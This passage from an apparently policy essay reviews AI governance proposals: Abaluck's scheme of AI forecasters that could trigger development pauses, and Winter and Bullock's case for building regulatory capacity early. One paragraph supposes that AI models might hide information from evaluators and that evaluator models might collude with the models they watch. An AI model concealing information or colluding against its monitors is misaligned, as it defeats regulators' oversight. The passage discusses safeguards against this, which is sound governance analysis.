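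AI forecasters are not yet good enough to do this alone. In Abaluck's analysis of a public forecasting benchmark, the best language models were about as accurate as the median member of the public and less accurate than superforecasters. Access to confidential information might close that gap. Abaluck would first test the AI forecasters on more frequent events, such as release dates and the scores of unreleased models, and use superforecasters alongside them until the AI matched human accuracy.

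Success on those questions might not carry over to estimating the risk of disasters. If a pause would cost $2 billion and would certainly prevent a disaster costing $1 trillion, it is worth ordering when the risk is at least 0.2%. Suppose evaluators estimate the risk at exactly that. If they are right, one in 500 such cases would end in disaster without a pause, on average. If the true risk is 0.02%, one in 5,000 would. No regulator could wait for enough cases to tell which figure is right, even though only the higher one justifies the pause.

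A pause also makes it impossible to check whether it was necessary, because the forecast behind it was about what would happen if work continued. A developer that thought the evaluators were too pessimistic couldn't prove it, nor could an official who agreed with the evaluators show that the pause had saved anyone.

Abaluck does not set a threshold, but suggests that a risk of extinction above 10% within a year would require immediate action. A regulator would also need a rule for combining risks. The proposal says it could use the largest one, but that would understate the total, since two independent risks of 1% each give almost a 2% chance of at least one disaster.

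Developers or the models themselves might hide information from the evaluators, and the evaluators might collude with the models they were watching. Abaluck proposes using evaluators from different sources, keeping their identities secret from developers, and punishing deliberate concealment with heavy fines, loss of permission to train models or criminal charges. To protect trade secrets, the evaluators would run in isolated environments and release only probabilities and sealed explanations for the regulator. Companies could try the system voluntarily, but Congress would have to pass a law to make access and pauses compulsory, so the proposal faces the same obstacles there as a testing law.

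### Preparing to regulate before deciding how

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock argue that governments should avoid heavy AI regulation now but build the capacity to regulate quickly later, an approach that does not depend on an accurate forecast. Their argument assumes that AI as transformative as the Industrial Revolution is a real possibility within about ten years, that its benefits will probably outweigh its risks, and that nobody yet knows how best to govern it. They also expect that governments will eventually have to regulate it and will need a long time to learn how.

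Winter and Bullock's list includes reporting requirements, whistleblower protection, secure ways to share information with allies, better security for model weights, the capacity to test models before release, and legal definitions that officials can update without a new statute. Taxpayers would bear most of the cost, and Winter and Bullock expect the burden on companies to be negligible.

Fully equipping CAISI would cost about $74 million a year on top of its regular budget, or $370 million over five years, which is small compared with the damage a disaster could do. If there were a 40% chance of a $100 billion incident in that time, reducing the loss from it by 1% would save an expected $400 million, more than the extra funding.

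The laws passed after disasters also suggest that it helps to prepare policy in advance. The drug laws of 1938 and 1962 and the oil-spill law of 1990 grew out of years of earlier work in Congress, so legislators did not have to invent a policy during a crisis. Preparation did not guarantee success, since supporters of background checks also had a bill ready and failed to pass it.

But capacity is less neutral than the essay suggests. Winter and Bullock want governments to be ready for measures such as compulsory testing, which would burden developers if it delayed their releases. Flexible powers can also be abused. An agency with more staff and wider discretion could issue more directives like the one against Anthropic in June 2026, unless the law that created it required published standards and quick court review.

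Speed is a harder problem for the plan. Winter and Bullock warn that governments may miss their chance if they start building capacity only once the risks are obvious. Waiting until then to grant legal authority carries the same risk. Even the fastest of the disaster laws took about eight months, and AI that automates its own development might become dangerous sooner. A well-staffed office could then see the danger coming but have to wait for Congress to let it stop a model.
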